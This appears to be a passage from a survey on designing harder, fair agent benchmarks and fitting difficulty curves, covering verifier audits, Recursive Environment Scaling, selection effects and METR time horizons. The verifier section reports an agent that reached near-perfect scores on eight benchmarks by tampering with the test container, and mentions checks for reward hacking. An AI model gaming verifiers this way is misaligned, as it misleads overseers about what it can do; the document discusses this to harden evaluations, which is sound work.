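- One decoy in each of 15 gaps leaves 2 to the power 15, or 32,768 grids.

One of the listed combinations is also impossible as described. It specifies 25 decoys for a single gap with 25 candidates, but one candidate is correct, so at most 24 can be decoys.

A single difficulty curve shows only one line through the 54 combinations. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the number of gaps at 15 and added decoys, and all three models scored lower. That curve doesn't show whether decoys would do as much harm with only one gap. A two-way table, with gaps on one axis and decoys on the other, would. If decoys lower the score by about the same amount however many gaps there are, the two parameters act separately. If the drop gets larger as gaps are added, gaps and decoys together lower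 the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

The stronger models' scores fell as either parameter rose. Average scores ranged from 0.6 percent for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 84.9 percent for the largest. The smallest model scored near zero in almost every cell of its table, so its scores don't show which parameter was harder for it.

### Does the table show a capability boundary?

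Yang and colleagues say that the benchmark identifies each model's capability boundary, the combination of gaps and decoys beyond which the model fails. Their data show that success declines as the tasks get harder and that larger models generally succeed on harder combinations, but the data are too sparse to locate a boundary precisely. Each cell of a model's table averages only six attempts, one per domain. If a model succeeds in three of the six, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 19 to 81 percent. The overall trend is much more reliable because it is based on all 324 attempts.

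The six domains also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Qwen3.5-27B solved between 37 and 43 of the 54 instances in each domain, and differences that small could easily be due to chance, so its result seems not to depend much on whether the items are courses or computer parts. But all six domains have the same grid, the same number of candidates, the same kinds of tools, and a check that returns only yes or no. An agent that handles the yes-or-no check badly would have trouble in every domain, even if it planned well in other kinds of task.

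The step limit may also have affected the result for some models. MiniMax-M2.1 took an average of 454 steps out of a maximum of 600, while Qwen3.5-27B took 175. Since a sixth of the instances have only one gap, many of MiniMax-M2.1's attempts at larger grids probably reached the limit. Its boundary might move if it had more steps.

### Two kinds of difficulty or eight factors

Keren and colleagues divide difficulty into two kinds. Structural difficulty comes from the correct sequence of tool calls, including its length and how many calls change records. Interaction difficulty comes from the circumstances in which the agent has to find that sequence, such as vague instructions, misleading records and a difficult user.

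Given this division, an experiment can change only the interaction difficulty. Keren and colleagues first generated a plausible sequence of tool calls and had a language model write a clear task that required it. They then had a model add decoy records and make the user less helpful, without changing the correct calls. In the easy version of one task, a traveller gives his reservation numbers when asked and requests one change at a time. In the hard version, he tells the agent to look the reservations up, insists on paying with a card that isn't on file, and claims a higher membership level than he has.

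Success rates were 36 to 55 percent lower on the hard versions when Gemini 3 wrote them, and 16 to 37 percent lower when GPT-5.2 did. The sequence of correct calls was the same in both versions, so structural difficulty can't explain the drop. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the decoy records from that of the user. A difficult user isn't necessary for a large drop. In a smaller experiment on AppWorld, where agents write code and no user takes part, hardening the tasks reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 86 to 56 percent.

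The comparison between the old and new benchmarks is harder to interpret because both kinds of difficulty increased at once. With GPT-5.2 as the user, Gemini 3 Flash solved 82 percent of the original airline tasks and 56 percent of the new ones, but the average correct sequence also grew from 2.84 calls to 11.36.

Shen and colleagues use a more detailed scheme with eight factors:

- vague goals and unstated constraints
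- similar tools, or tools whose inputs the agent must infer
- large numbers of linked records
- evidence spread across long documents or several files
- plans with many dependent steps that may need to change
- sources that conflict or are out of date
- information that emerges gradually
- risky actions that require confirmation, recovery or refusal.

In Keren and colleagues' terms, the fifth factor is mostly structural, while most of the others are interaction difficulty. The longer list is more useful for checking whether a benchmark covers different kinds of problem. But OmniaBench combines several factors in a single task and reports scores by type of task, domain and capability rather than by factor. We therefore can't tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score of 57.14 percent which of the eight factors caused its failures. The factors also have no numbered levels, so they can't be the horizontal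 axis of a difficulty curve.

*LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) labels 134 personal-assistant tasks with six factors, such as reliance on several services or a corrupted starting state. Among the stronger models, a task's factors accounted for 18.6 percent of the variation in scores between tasks, compared with 9.6 percent for its domain. These labels provide weaker evidence of cause than Keren and colleagues' paired tasks, because tasks with different labels may also differ in other ways.

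### Changing one parameter, two or all of them

A tester can change one parameter while keeping the others fixed, try every combination of levels for two parameters, or raise all the parameters together. The table shows the total number of attempts each method requires, assuming five levels per parameter and 20 attempts at each setting.

| Design | Settings | Attempts per agent | What the result can show |
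|---|---|---|---|
| Change one parameter | 5 | 100 | Its effect at the chosen level of the others |
| Cross two parameters | 25 | 500 | The effect of each, and whether it depends on the other |
| Raise all together | 5 | 100 | Whether harder settings lower success, but not why |

Testing every combination of factors quickly becomes impractical. Even if each of OmniaBench's eight factors were either present or absent, there would be 256 combinations, and 20 attempts at each would mean 5,120 attempts per agent. Twenty attempts per setting are also enough to detect only large effects, because the difference between two settings has a standard error of about 16 percentage points when success rates are near 50 percent.

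Raising everything together can hide important differences between agents. The following success rates are invented:

| Setting | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gap, no decoys | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 15 gaps, no decoys | 35% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 gap, 15 decoys | 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 15 gaps, 15 decoys | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A tester who raised gaps and decoys together would run only the first and last settings, and the three agents would look identical. The middle rows show that Agent A has trouble with long timetables and Agent B with decoys, while Agent C can handle either one but not both together. A tester who changed one parameter at a time from the easiest setting would see no problem with Agent C.

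*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* reports a similar result from 50 mazes that varied in path length, gates and distractors. Whether length or gates explained more of the variation in agents' progress depended on which mazes were included. Across all attempts, the length of the shortest solution explained 17.1 percent and the number of gates explained 12.2 percent. On mazes with solutions of at most 45 actions, gates explained 25.5 percent and length only 1.2 percent. Length explained more in the full set because it varied so widely there, and the longest mazes brought progress close to zero.

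Even these figures don't fully separate the effects of length and gates. Each calculation considered only one difficulty parameter, so if longer mazes also had more gates, part of the apparent effect of length could come from gates, or the reverse. A more direct test would run the same maze with and without its gate, keeping the shortest solution the same length.

Raising several parameters together, as the levels in *Agentick* do, is still a quick way to find a level at which an agent fails. The tester can then raise each parameter alone. With two parameters, this adds only two settings, or 40 attempts, and is enough to tell apart agents as different as A, B and C.

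## Building harder versions that are still fair

A harder version of a task is fair if an agent with the capability being tested can still pass it under the test conditions and an agent without that capability can't. Raising a difficulty parameter can break either requirement. Good agents will fail if the new version has no solution, or none within the budget, or if its verifier rejects correct work, and weak agents can pass if the verifier accepts unfinished work. A broken instance can lower a difficulty curve just as a hard one does, so the tester has to check for these faults before comparing agents.

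### Seven steps

The order matters because most steps rely on earlier ones:

1. Generate the harder instance with a program, and keep the settings and random seed so that others can rebuild it.
2. Prove that a solution exists and that an agent can carry it out within the budget.
3. Check that the goal and the underlying facts are the same as in the easier version.
4. Test the verifier on attempts whose correctness the tester already knows.
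5. Look for shortcuts, meaning ways to pass without doing the task.
6. Have people review a random sample of the instances.
7. Freeze the set, and only then compare agents on it.

The course timetable always has a solution because its program starts from a correct, complete one. Other environments need a solver or a recorded run of a working solution to show that they can be solved. Testers sometimes skip this check. The disputed puzzle experiments of 2025 included River Crossing instances that had no solution. *EnvHarness* (2026) describes a language model that redesigns training environments and is warned that making success impossible does not count as increasing difficulty.

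Adding decoys to the timetable doesn't change the rules or the correct courses, so any drop in success comes from the decoys. Raising the minimum number of credits could change which timetable is correct, and the tester would then be comparing two different problems. The tester has to finalize the set of instances before the comparison, because repairing or dropping instances after seeing which agents failed them makes the test depend on the results.

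### One specification for the task and its verifier

An agent task has four parts: the instruction, the starting state of the environment, a reference solution and the verifier. When people write these separately, they can describe slightly different tasks. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) calls this artifact drift. Making a task harder risks drift. If a tester changes the instruction to require 90 credits but the verifier still accepts 85, an agent can pass the harder version by solving the easier one.

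Rana and Ivanov address this by writing each kind of task once, as a specification of decisions, rules and an objective that a solver can handle. A program draws values such as order quantities, deadlines and stock levels and passes them to the solver. If the solver finds a best solution, other programs turn the same specification into the instruction, the starting database, the reference solution and the verifier. Otherwise, the pipeline discards those values. They used this method to produce ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, software that companies use to manage orders, stock and production.

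To get those 300 tasks, the pipeline discarded 732 draws as infeasible. In 457 of those cases the solver had only run out of time, which doesn't prove that no solution exists, so the benchmark may lack some tasks that are solvable but hard for a solver. Discarding solvable tasks does less harm than keeping unsolvable ones, which every agent would fail regardless of ability.

Rana and Ivanov then checked every task with an agent that did nothing, which scored zero on all 300, and with a replay of the reference solution, which earned full marks on all 300. The do-nothing check is easy to run and worth including. They note that a do-nothing agent passes 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, an older customer-service benchmark. Knowing the best possible solution also helps, because an attempt that beat it while following every rule would reveal a flaw in the verifier or the specification.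 They found no such case in 16,159 attempts.

The generator's settings made tasks harder for every kind of agent. Agents that wrote code solved 70.5 percent of the easy tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 22.3 percent of the hard ones. Agents that used a browser solved 46.5 and 7.7 percent. Agents mostly failed by breaking a stated rule, not by choosing an expensive plan. Hard tasks may have lower success rates partly because they give agents more chances to fail, since the verifier runs about 56 checks on an easy task and 123 on a hard one. An agent that passed each check 99 percent of the time, independently, would pass all of them on 57 percent of easy tasks and 29 percent of hard ones.

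If the expert forgets to include a business rule in the shared specification, the instruction, reference solution and verifier will all omit it, and both automatic checks will still pass. Someone who knows the work has to catch the omission, so Rana and Ivanov had ERP specialists spend about twenty hours reviewing early tasks.

Many tasks can't be written as a problem for a solver, but a tester can still change all their parts together. The system in *Skill2Env* (2026) examines how an agent handled a task and whether it bypassed the intended challenges, then revises the instruction, workspace and evaluator in one coordinated update.

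### Testing the verifier

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) test verifiers with four kinds of attempt. The verifier must accept the reference solution and an equivalent, which is a different correct solution. It must reject an attempt that does nothing and a near-miss, such as the reference with one step removed or one value changed. For the timetable, an equivalent would place the same courses in another order, and a near-miss would have one decoy in an otherwise correct grid. On some benchmarks they also deleted the verifier's checks one at a time, to see whether any of these attempts would expose the gap, and ran everything three times to catch unstable verdicts.

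The audit confirmed faults in the official verifiers of six benchmarks. Some verifiers were too strict, but more were too lenient. In τ²-Bench, the verifiers for 33 of 146 airline and banking tasks accepted at least one near-miss, and those for 23 others gave full marks for doing nothing. In DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the verifiers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one block of its changes missing. MCP-Atlas uses a language model as its verifier, and on 72 of 500 tasks the model's verdict changed when it judged the same input again. In Agents' Last Exam, the verifier for one data-processing task accepted a result that assigned every transaction to an unknown customer.

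A tester should also run the reference solution on the machines that will run the agents. Zhang and colleagues excluded 22 of 66 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks from the Veritas audit because the reference solutions failed the tasks' tests in the audit's setup. An agent with a correct solution might have failed those tests too.

A verifier with sound checks can still be open to tampering. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Hao Wang, had an agent try to cheat on eight well-known agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that, without solving a task, the agent scored 100 percent or almost 100 percent on six of them, about 98 percent on GAIA and 73 percent on OSWorld. Zhang and colleagues explain why an exploit of this kind worked on Terminal-Bench and on two versions of SWE-bench, Verified and Pro. The agent, or code it had written,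 could change the container where the tests ran, and the official verifier trusted whatever result came out.

The Berkeley result shows that the verifiers would accept results produced by tampering, but it doesn't show that any model on the leaderboards had cheated. Running the tests in a clean copy that the agent can't modify prevents this kind of tampering.

A benchmark that stays in use may need to pass these checks more than once. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that a more capable agent may exploit a loophole that was harmless when the designers built the test. The benchmark therefore needs new audits even if its tasks haven't changed. If the tasks are repaired, it also needs a new version number so that nobody compares scores from before and after the repair.

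### Recursive Environment Scaling

*Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (Jing, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies many of these steps to existing benchmarks. It keeps each task's goal, facts and completion requirements but makes the information the agent needs harder to reach.

The proposer, a language model called GPT-5.6 Sol, inspects the environment and chooses changes from a library, which contains 17 kinds of change for one of the benchmarks. It can split a file into pieces, put records behind an index that the agent has to rebuild, or hold data back until the agent has prepared an export. It can also chain changes so that one step needs the output of another. If the new version passes validation, it becomes the starting point for the next round, up to ten accepted changes. The instructions to the agent describe the new access steps.

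To validate a harder version, a program first applies the declared changes to the previous version and compares the result with the files the proposer submitted, to catch any undeclared changes. It also confirms that the goal, facts and grader are the same. Then it opens a fresh session and, using only the interface available to the agent, follows the references, carries out the preparation steps and tries to recover the original records. It rejects the version if records are missing or duplicated, a reference is invalid, a preparation step never ends, or the agent could open the original file directly. The proposer receives the error report and can revise its changes.

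Three researchers also reviewed 20 tasks from each of the three benchmarks, comparing each original with its final version. They found no altered goals, missing information, leaked answers or ways around the scoring. With only 60 tasks reviewed, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 5 percent.

Jing and colleagues then froze the environments and had six models attempt each of 294 tasks once in the original version and once in the final version. Claw-Eval-Live contains office workflows, Workspace-Bench-Lite contains tasks that span many related files, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 contains command-line work. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed before and after scaling.

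| Model | Claw-Eval-Live (105 tasks) | Workspace-Bench-Lite (100) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.86 → 5.71 | 63 → 46 | 91.01 → 43.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.71 → 26.67 | 61 → 49 | 88.76 → 44.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.67 → 28.57 | 70 → 51 | 89.89 → 47.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 80.95 → 23.81 | 59 → 45 | 80.90 → 39.33 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.86 → 22.86 | 67 → 49 | 86.52 → 41.57 |
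| Kimi K3 | 84.76 → 13.33 | 65 → 48 | 88.76 → 42.70 |

Success fell in all 18 comparisons. On Claw-Eval-Live, partial credit fell too, so the pass mark doesn't explain the drop. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score there went from 91 to 35 out of 100.

In one Claw-Eval-Live task, the agent has to match a company's customer, bank and invoice records, find the discrepancies and write a report. In the original version, it can get the records by opening three files. The first round of changes adds links the agent must look up and an export it must prepare. The second adds an archive, a record format to work out and a damaged index to repair, and the third adds constraints on how the data is encoded. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 3 tool calls in the original and scored 0.98 out of 1. In the final version, it made 171 calls and scored zero. It was still collecting records when it reached the 50-turn limit, so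 it never produced the report. Its score does not show whether it could have reconciled the records once it had them.

### Failing at the task or running out of turns

A turn is one response from the model, which can contain several tool calls. The limit of 50 turns was generous for the original Claw-Eval-Live tasks, which took DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 3.55 turns on average. In a separate set of runs, Jing and colleagues tested the same model after each round of changes, and its success rate fell sharply as its average number of turns approached the limit. With one round, it passed 63 of the 105 tasks and used 33.7 turns on average. With up to two rounds, it passed 18 and used 46.9. With up to three, it passed 8 and used 48.8.

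Jing and colleagues report that 75 percent of attempts ended at the turn limit with the largest depth budget, ten rounds. But this is a running average over all budgets from zero to ten, so it includes the easy original tasks. The share for the final versions alone was almost certainly higher, because attempts at them averaged 48.9 turns. The depth budget is also a maximum. Only one task went through all ten rounds, and 87 of the 105 stopped after three or fewer.

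An experiment on 15 of the tasks shows how closely success was related to the number of turns. Jing and colleagues removed the chained dependencies from the saved final versions but kept the facts and the individual changes. They also rebuilt the versions from scratch in three ways: with the full method, with every round restarting from the original task, and with a library of only six kinds of change.

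| Version of the 15 tasks | Tasks passed | Mean turns | Mean tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 2.9 | 7 |
| Saved final version | 0 | 50.0 | 227 |
| Saved version without dependencies | 15 | 19.1 | 86 |
| Rebuilt with the full method | 1 | 49.7 | 164 |
| Rebuilt, each round from the original | 14 | 21.2 | 90 |
| Rebuilt with six kinds of change | 12 | 18.5 | 40 |

Removing the dependencies raised success from 0 to 100 percent and cut the average attempt from 50 turns to 19. The dependencies clearly caused the failures, either because the agent understood what to do but ran out of turns, or because it lost track of what to do and used up its turns as a result. The experiment can't separate these explanations because removing the dependencies also removed the work they created.

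Some evidence supports each explanation. The agent passed all the versions without dependencies, even though they took more than six times as many turns as the originals, so extra work alone didn't make it fail when it had enough turns. In the reconciliation task, it was still working through the added steps when it ran out of turns, and had at one point resolved 37 references in a single query. On the other hand, Claude Opus 5 passed 30 of the 105 final versions under the same 50-turn limit, so at least those 30 can be completed within it. Opus may have needed fewer steps or made more calls in each turn.

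The obvious test would be to raise the turn limit, but Jing and colleagues report no run of the finished environments with more than 50 turns. They used a limit of 60 only in the attempts that helped them decide when to stop making a task harder. They also don't report how many turns the shortest solution takes. Their validation program proves that an agent can recover the records, but not that it can recover them and write the report within 50 turns, and the human reviewers' checklist didn't cover the turn limit either. The results show that these agents did much worse under a fixed turn limit when the environment required more work, but they don't establish that the agents couldn't do the work.

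Adding the missing step would take little work, because the validation program already performs the access steps and could count the turns they need. The tester could then set the limit at, say, three times that number plus the turns used on the original task, and rerun a sample with double the limit to see whether success rises. The tester would need to adjust the time limit in the same way. On Claw-Eval-Live, time limits ranged from 3 to 10 minutes and stayed the same when a task of about three turns became one of about fifty.

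The procedure also varies from one build to the next. One task scored 0 out of 100 in the saved version and 98 in the rebuilt one, although both had the same planned number of rounds. "Five rounds of changes" therefore describes difficulty much less precisely than "five gaps in a timetable". To get a difficulty curve from this method, a tester would need several builds of every task at each number of rounds.

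### What the training results add

Jing and colleagues also used the method to produce training data. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 8,428 recorded runs by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, taken either from original environments or from scaled ones, and tested the resulting models on the original benchmarks. Models trained on runs from scaled environments scored higher in all nine comparisons, by 7 to 14.6 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, the largest model scored 38.2 percent after training on runs from scaled environments, compared with 23.6 percent after training on runs from the originals.

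This is good evidence that agents can learn something useful from the scaled environments. Training in environments full of broken references or missing records probably wouldn't help with ordinary tasks. But good practice material isn't necessarily a fair test. For example, a task that nobody can finish in 50 turns might still teach an agent to look things up carefully.

The runs used for training also differ from those behind the benchmark scores. Jing and colleagues kept only runs that scored at least 0.8 in the original environments, and applied the same selection rules to the scaled ones. The training gains therefore come from harder versions that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could largely solve, and are little evidence about the ones it failed. Both training sets had the same number of runs, but runs in scaled environments may be longer, which would give the model more text to learn from. Jing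 and colleagues trained each model once per condition, so it's unclear how much the gains would vary if training were repeated.

### Stopping when one model fails

In Recursive Environment Scaling, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash makes three attempts at the new version after some rounds. If it fails all three, the process stops and that version is final. The proposer doesn't use these results to plan its changes, but the finished set still consists largely of versions that this model had just failed.

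Selecting tasks this way can make equally good models look different. Suppose models A and B each fail half of a large pool of tasks, and their failures are unrelated. A tester who keeps only the tasks that A failed will report 0 percent for A and 50 percent for B. Running A again removes the part of the gap caused by bad luck, since A will now pass some of those tasks, but not the part caused by weaknesses that A has and B lacks.

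Jing and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash again on the frozen set, so luck can't explain its result. It still fell furthest on Claw-Eval-Live. It tied for fourth among the six models on the original tasks but came last on the final versions, with 6 passes against 14 for Kimi K3 and at least 24 for each of the others. Selection against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would produce this pattern, but so would the model being worse at long tasks.

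The other two benchmarks offer little evidence of a selection effect. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also fell furthest on Terminal-Bench, but only by one task, and Claude Opus 5 fell furthest on Workspace-Bench-Lite. Repeating the process with another model in the stopping role would show whether that model then drops the most. Until then, the comparison between DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the other five models on Claw-Eval-Live isn't safe to use as a ranking.

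This problem arose in language tests before it arose in agent tests. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined language test sets from which one model had filtered out the easy items. Models built on the same pretrained model as the filter dropped several places in the ranking. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that filtering can remove all the items that test a skill, because the filtering model has already mastered it.

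A filter based on one model may also fail to protect against a stronger one. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used four-option questions from Ukrainian judges' exams and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer without seeing the question. On the remaining items, Haiku did slightly worse than guessing, but GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5 percent correctly with the question hidden. These were single questions, but agent tasks probably have the same problem, so finding in step 5 that one model can't use a shortcut doesn't show that the shortcut is gone.

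Using several models to select tasks makes the set less dependent on any one model's quirks. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks and kept the groups with the lowest average scores across Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) raises difficulty through unfamiliar scenarios, rarer skills and longer execution, rather than by selecting on any target model's failures. For a difficulty curve, the simplest protection is to fix the levels in advance and keep every valid instance, regardless of which models fail it.

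### Tuning a generator to a target success rate

Testers who fix the difficulty levels in advance may guess badly and get a ceiling or floor effect. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) describes BeTaL, a method that automates the search for useful settings.

The tester supplies a task generator with adjustable parameters, a target model and a desired success rate. A second language model, the designer, proposes values for the parameters. The generator produces a small batch of tasks with known answers, the target model attempts them, and a program calculates the gap between the observed and the desired success rate. The designer then receives a summary of all the rounds so far and proposes new values. After ten rounds, the method returns the settings with the smallest gap.

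Dsouza and colleagues tried this on arithmetic puzzles, spatial puzzles on a grid and airline tasks based on τ-bench. They aimed for success rates of 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent from o4-mini, now an old model. The final benchmarks designed by GPT-5 missed these targets by an average of 5.3 to 13.2 percentage points, depending on the kind of task. A random search that reused its best settings missed by 8.4 to 21.3 points. The uncertainty is large because each experiment ran only three times. On the airline tasks, the average miss was 13.2 points, give or take 10.3. This is accurate enough to find a useful range of settings, but not to distinguish a 50 percent success rate from a 60 percent one.

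BeTaL selects settings rather than individual tasks, so the set keeps every task the generator produces at a chosen setting. This makes the set less likely to reflect one model's quirks than if it kept only the tasks that model failed. The set still depends partly on o4-mini, because the labels "easy" and "hard" describe that model's results. Dsouza and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark that is hard for the target model may be only moderately hard for a stronger one. At least on the airline tasks, BeTaL also came closer to the desired rates than the other search methods when Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested.

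A set of tasks can hit a target success rate and still be unfair. If 75 percent of the tasks were impossible and the rest trivial, the set would match a target of 25 percent exactly. BeTaL relies on the generator to produce valid tasks with correct answers, so the tester has to check the generator separately.

A difficulty parameter can stop measuring difficulty even when every answer is correct, as happens in the arithmetic puzzles. The agent has to find a sequence of operations that turns one number into another. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division each combine the current number with itself, so subtraction always gives zero. If the generator applies nine operations and then a subtraction, its setting is ten steps, but the agent can reach the result with one subtraction. Dsouza and colleagues mention such degenerate solutions, and BeTaL missed its target on these puzzles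 by the most when it aimed for hard ones. A tester can avoid this problem by computing the shortest solution for each instance and using its length as the difficulty parameter instead of the generator's setting.

For a difficulty curve, a loop like BeTaL is most useful as a preliminary search. It can show roughly the range of difficulty over which one agent's success falls from 90 to 25 percent. The tester can then space the levels evenly across that range and somewhat beyond it, generate new instances at each level, run the fairness checks, and freeze the set before testing any other agent.

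## Measuring success against difficulty

Once the set is frozen, the tester can run each agent and plot its success rate at every level of difficulty. Each point comes from a limited number of attempts, so the true success rate is uncertain. A curve fitted through the points adds assumptions about what happens between and beyond them. Both problems are worst at the highest difficulty levels, where testers look for an agent's limit.

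### How many instances and repeats

If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent attempts at one difficulty level, the usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 25 attempts and a success rate of 50 percent, the margin is about 20 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 30 to 70 percent.

When an agent fails every attempt, this formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the agent can never succeed. An agent with a true success rate of 11 percent will fail 25 times in a row about 5 percent of the time, so after 25 straight failures the tester can say only that the rate is probably below 11 percent.

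| Attempts at one level | Margin at an observed rate of 50 percent | Highest plausible rate after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 26 percent |
| 25 | ±20 points | 11 percent |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3 percent |
| 400 | ±5 points | 0.7 percent |

These figures assume that every attempt is independent, which is wrong if the tester runs the same instance several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

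Suppose GPT-5 solves the tasks in that last group half the time. The results of two runs of the same task then have a correlation *r* of 2/3. *m* runs of one task give as much information about the agent's average success rate as single runs of *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) separate tasks, so six runs of a task give only as much as single runs of about 1.4 tasks. With the same correlation, five runs of each of 5 instances give a margin of error of about 38 points, compared with 20 points for one run of each of 25 instances.

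Other models show the same pattern. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined METR's repeated runs for 26 models. If success depended only on the model and the length of the task, all runs of a task should have the same result about 60 percent of the time. The observed figure was 83 percent.

A tester with a fixed number of attempts should therefore usually use them on new instances. Repeating the same task helps show whether the agent can never do it or only fails sometimes, but a few runs are not enough to establish that it always or never succeeds. For example, an agent with a 90 percent chance of solving a task will pass six runs out of six about half the time.

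### The logistic curve

To summarise results from several levels, testers often fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100 percent to near zero as tasks get harder. When difficulty is the length of the task, the formula is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task of length *t*, and *h* is its 50 percent horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. The left side uses the natural logarithm, ln, to convert the probability to units called logits. A probability of 50 percent is 0 logits, 80 percent is 1.39, and 20 percent is −1.39. The term log₂(*h*/*t*) on the right is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach *h*. The slope *β* is the number of logits by which the probability of success falls each time the task's length doubles.

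Take an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling. To find its 80 percent horizon, divide 1.39 logits by 0.6, which gives 2.31 doublings. The 80 percent horizon is therefore 120 minutes halved 2.31 times, or about 24 minutes. The same curve predicts the following success rates:

| Task length | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80 percent |
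| 1 hour | 65 percent |
| 2 hours | 50 percent |
| 4 hours | 35 percent |
| 8 hours | 23 percent |

This agent's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop near two hours. With a steeper slope of 1.2, the 50 percent horizon would still be two hours, but the 80 percent horizon would be 54 minutes and the success rate at eight hours would be 8 percent. Because a gradual decline and a sharp one can have the same 50 percent horizon, a tester should also report the slope or a second horizon.

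The gap between the two horizons can be very large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. These estimates imply a slope of only about 0.4 logits per doubling of task length.

No theory of how agents fail requires the curve to be logistic. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fitted logistic curves to results on mathematical programming problems, calls the form convenient rather than a description of how a model's reasoning degrades. The constant-risk formula, applied to human working time, ranked the models almost the same way as the logistic curve and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

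### The Rasch model

The logistic curve needs a measure of difficulty that comes from outside the test results, such as task length. The Rasch model, the simplest item response model, estimates difficulty from the results themselves:

ln(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *a*ⱼ − *d*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that agent *j* solves instance *i*, *a*ⱼ is the agent's ability, and *d*ᵢ is the instance's difficulty. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one logit above it succeeds 73 percent of the time. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of passes and failures. Only the differences between these values have meaning, because adding 1 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged.

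The model assumes that instances have the same order of difficulty for every agent. If one agent has trouble with long timetables and another with decoys, no single list of difficulties will fit both. A tester who sees such a pattern should report each agent's ability to handle the two demands separately.

If all agents have the same slope *β*, the logistic curve is a Rasch model in which task length fully determines difficulty, with *d* equal to *β* log₂ *t* and *a* equal to *β* log₂ *h*. A logistic curve with one slope for all AI models made the most accurate predictions in a March 2026 analysis for METR, in which Alexander Barry compared about a dozen ways of fitting METR's data. He tested each by leaving out one group of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it.

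### How many levels

Two levels with success rates between zero and 100 percent are enough to determine a logistic curve, but not to show whether it fits. It takes more levels to reveal a plateau, a sudden drop or a level that is easier than the one below it. Five or six levels are a reasonable start, though their placement on the difficulty scale matters as much as their number.

A tester might run the earlier agent, with its 120-minute horizon and slope of 0.6, on five levels, each four times as long as the one before, with 25 different instances at each. If the levels run from 7.5 minutes to 32 hours, with the true horizon in the middle, the estimated horizon will usually be within a factor of 1.7 of the truth. If they run from 7 seconds to 30 minutes, the same 125 attempts give an estimate only within a factor of about 6. Most of those attempts are near-certain successes that provide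 little information, and the tester has to extend the curve well beyond the longest task.

A few easy levels are still useful as a check. If an agent fails 5 percent of trivial instances, those failures probably have a cause other than difficulty. METR's results show that such failures also affect the fit, sometimes in surprising ways.

### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known difficulty curve for agents. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people. METR collects many different tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, rather than lengthening one task in steps, as a tester can with the timetable. Long tasks may therefore differ from short ones in subject or in how clear the instructions are, as well as in length.

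METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest less than 30 hours. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete it as quickly as they can. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person finishes a task in one hour and another in four, its length is two hours.

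METR had no usable human times for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Measured times were scarcest for the hardest tasks. METR had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

For each model, METR chooses and adjusts a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then launches six runs of every task in the main set, with limits on tokens and time. Reviewers check the runs for reward hacking and for agents that ran out of tokens. METR then fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures. To give similar tasks less weight, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 related tasks has four times the influence of a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times.

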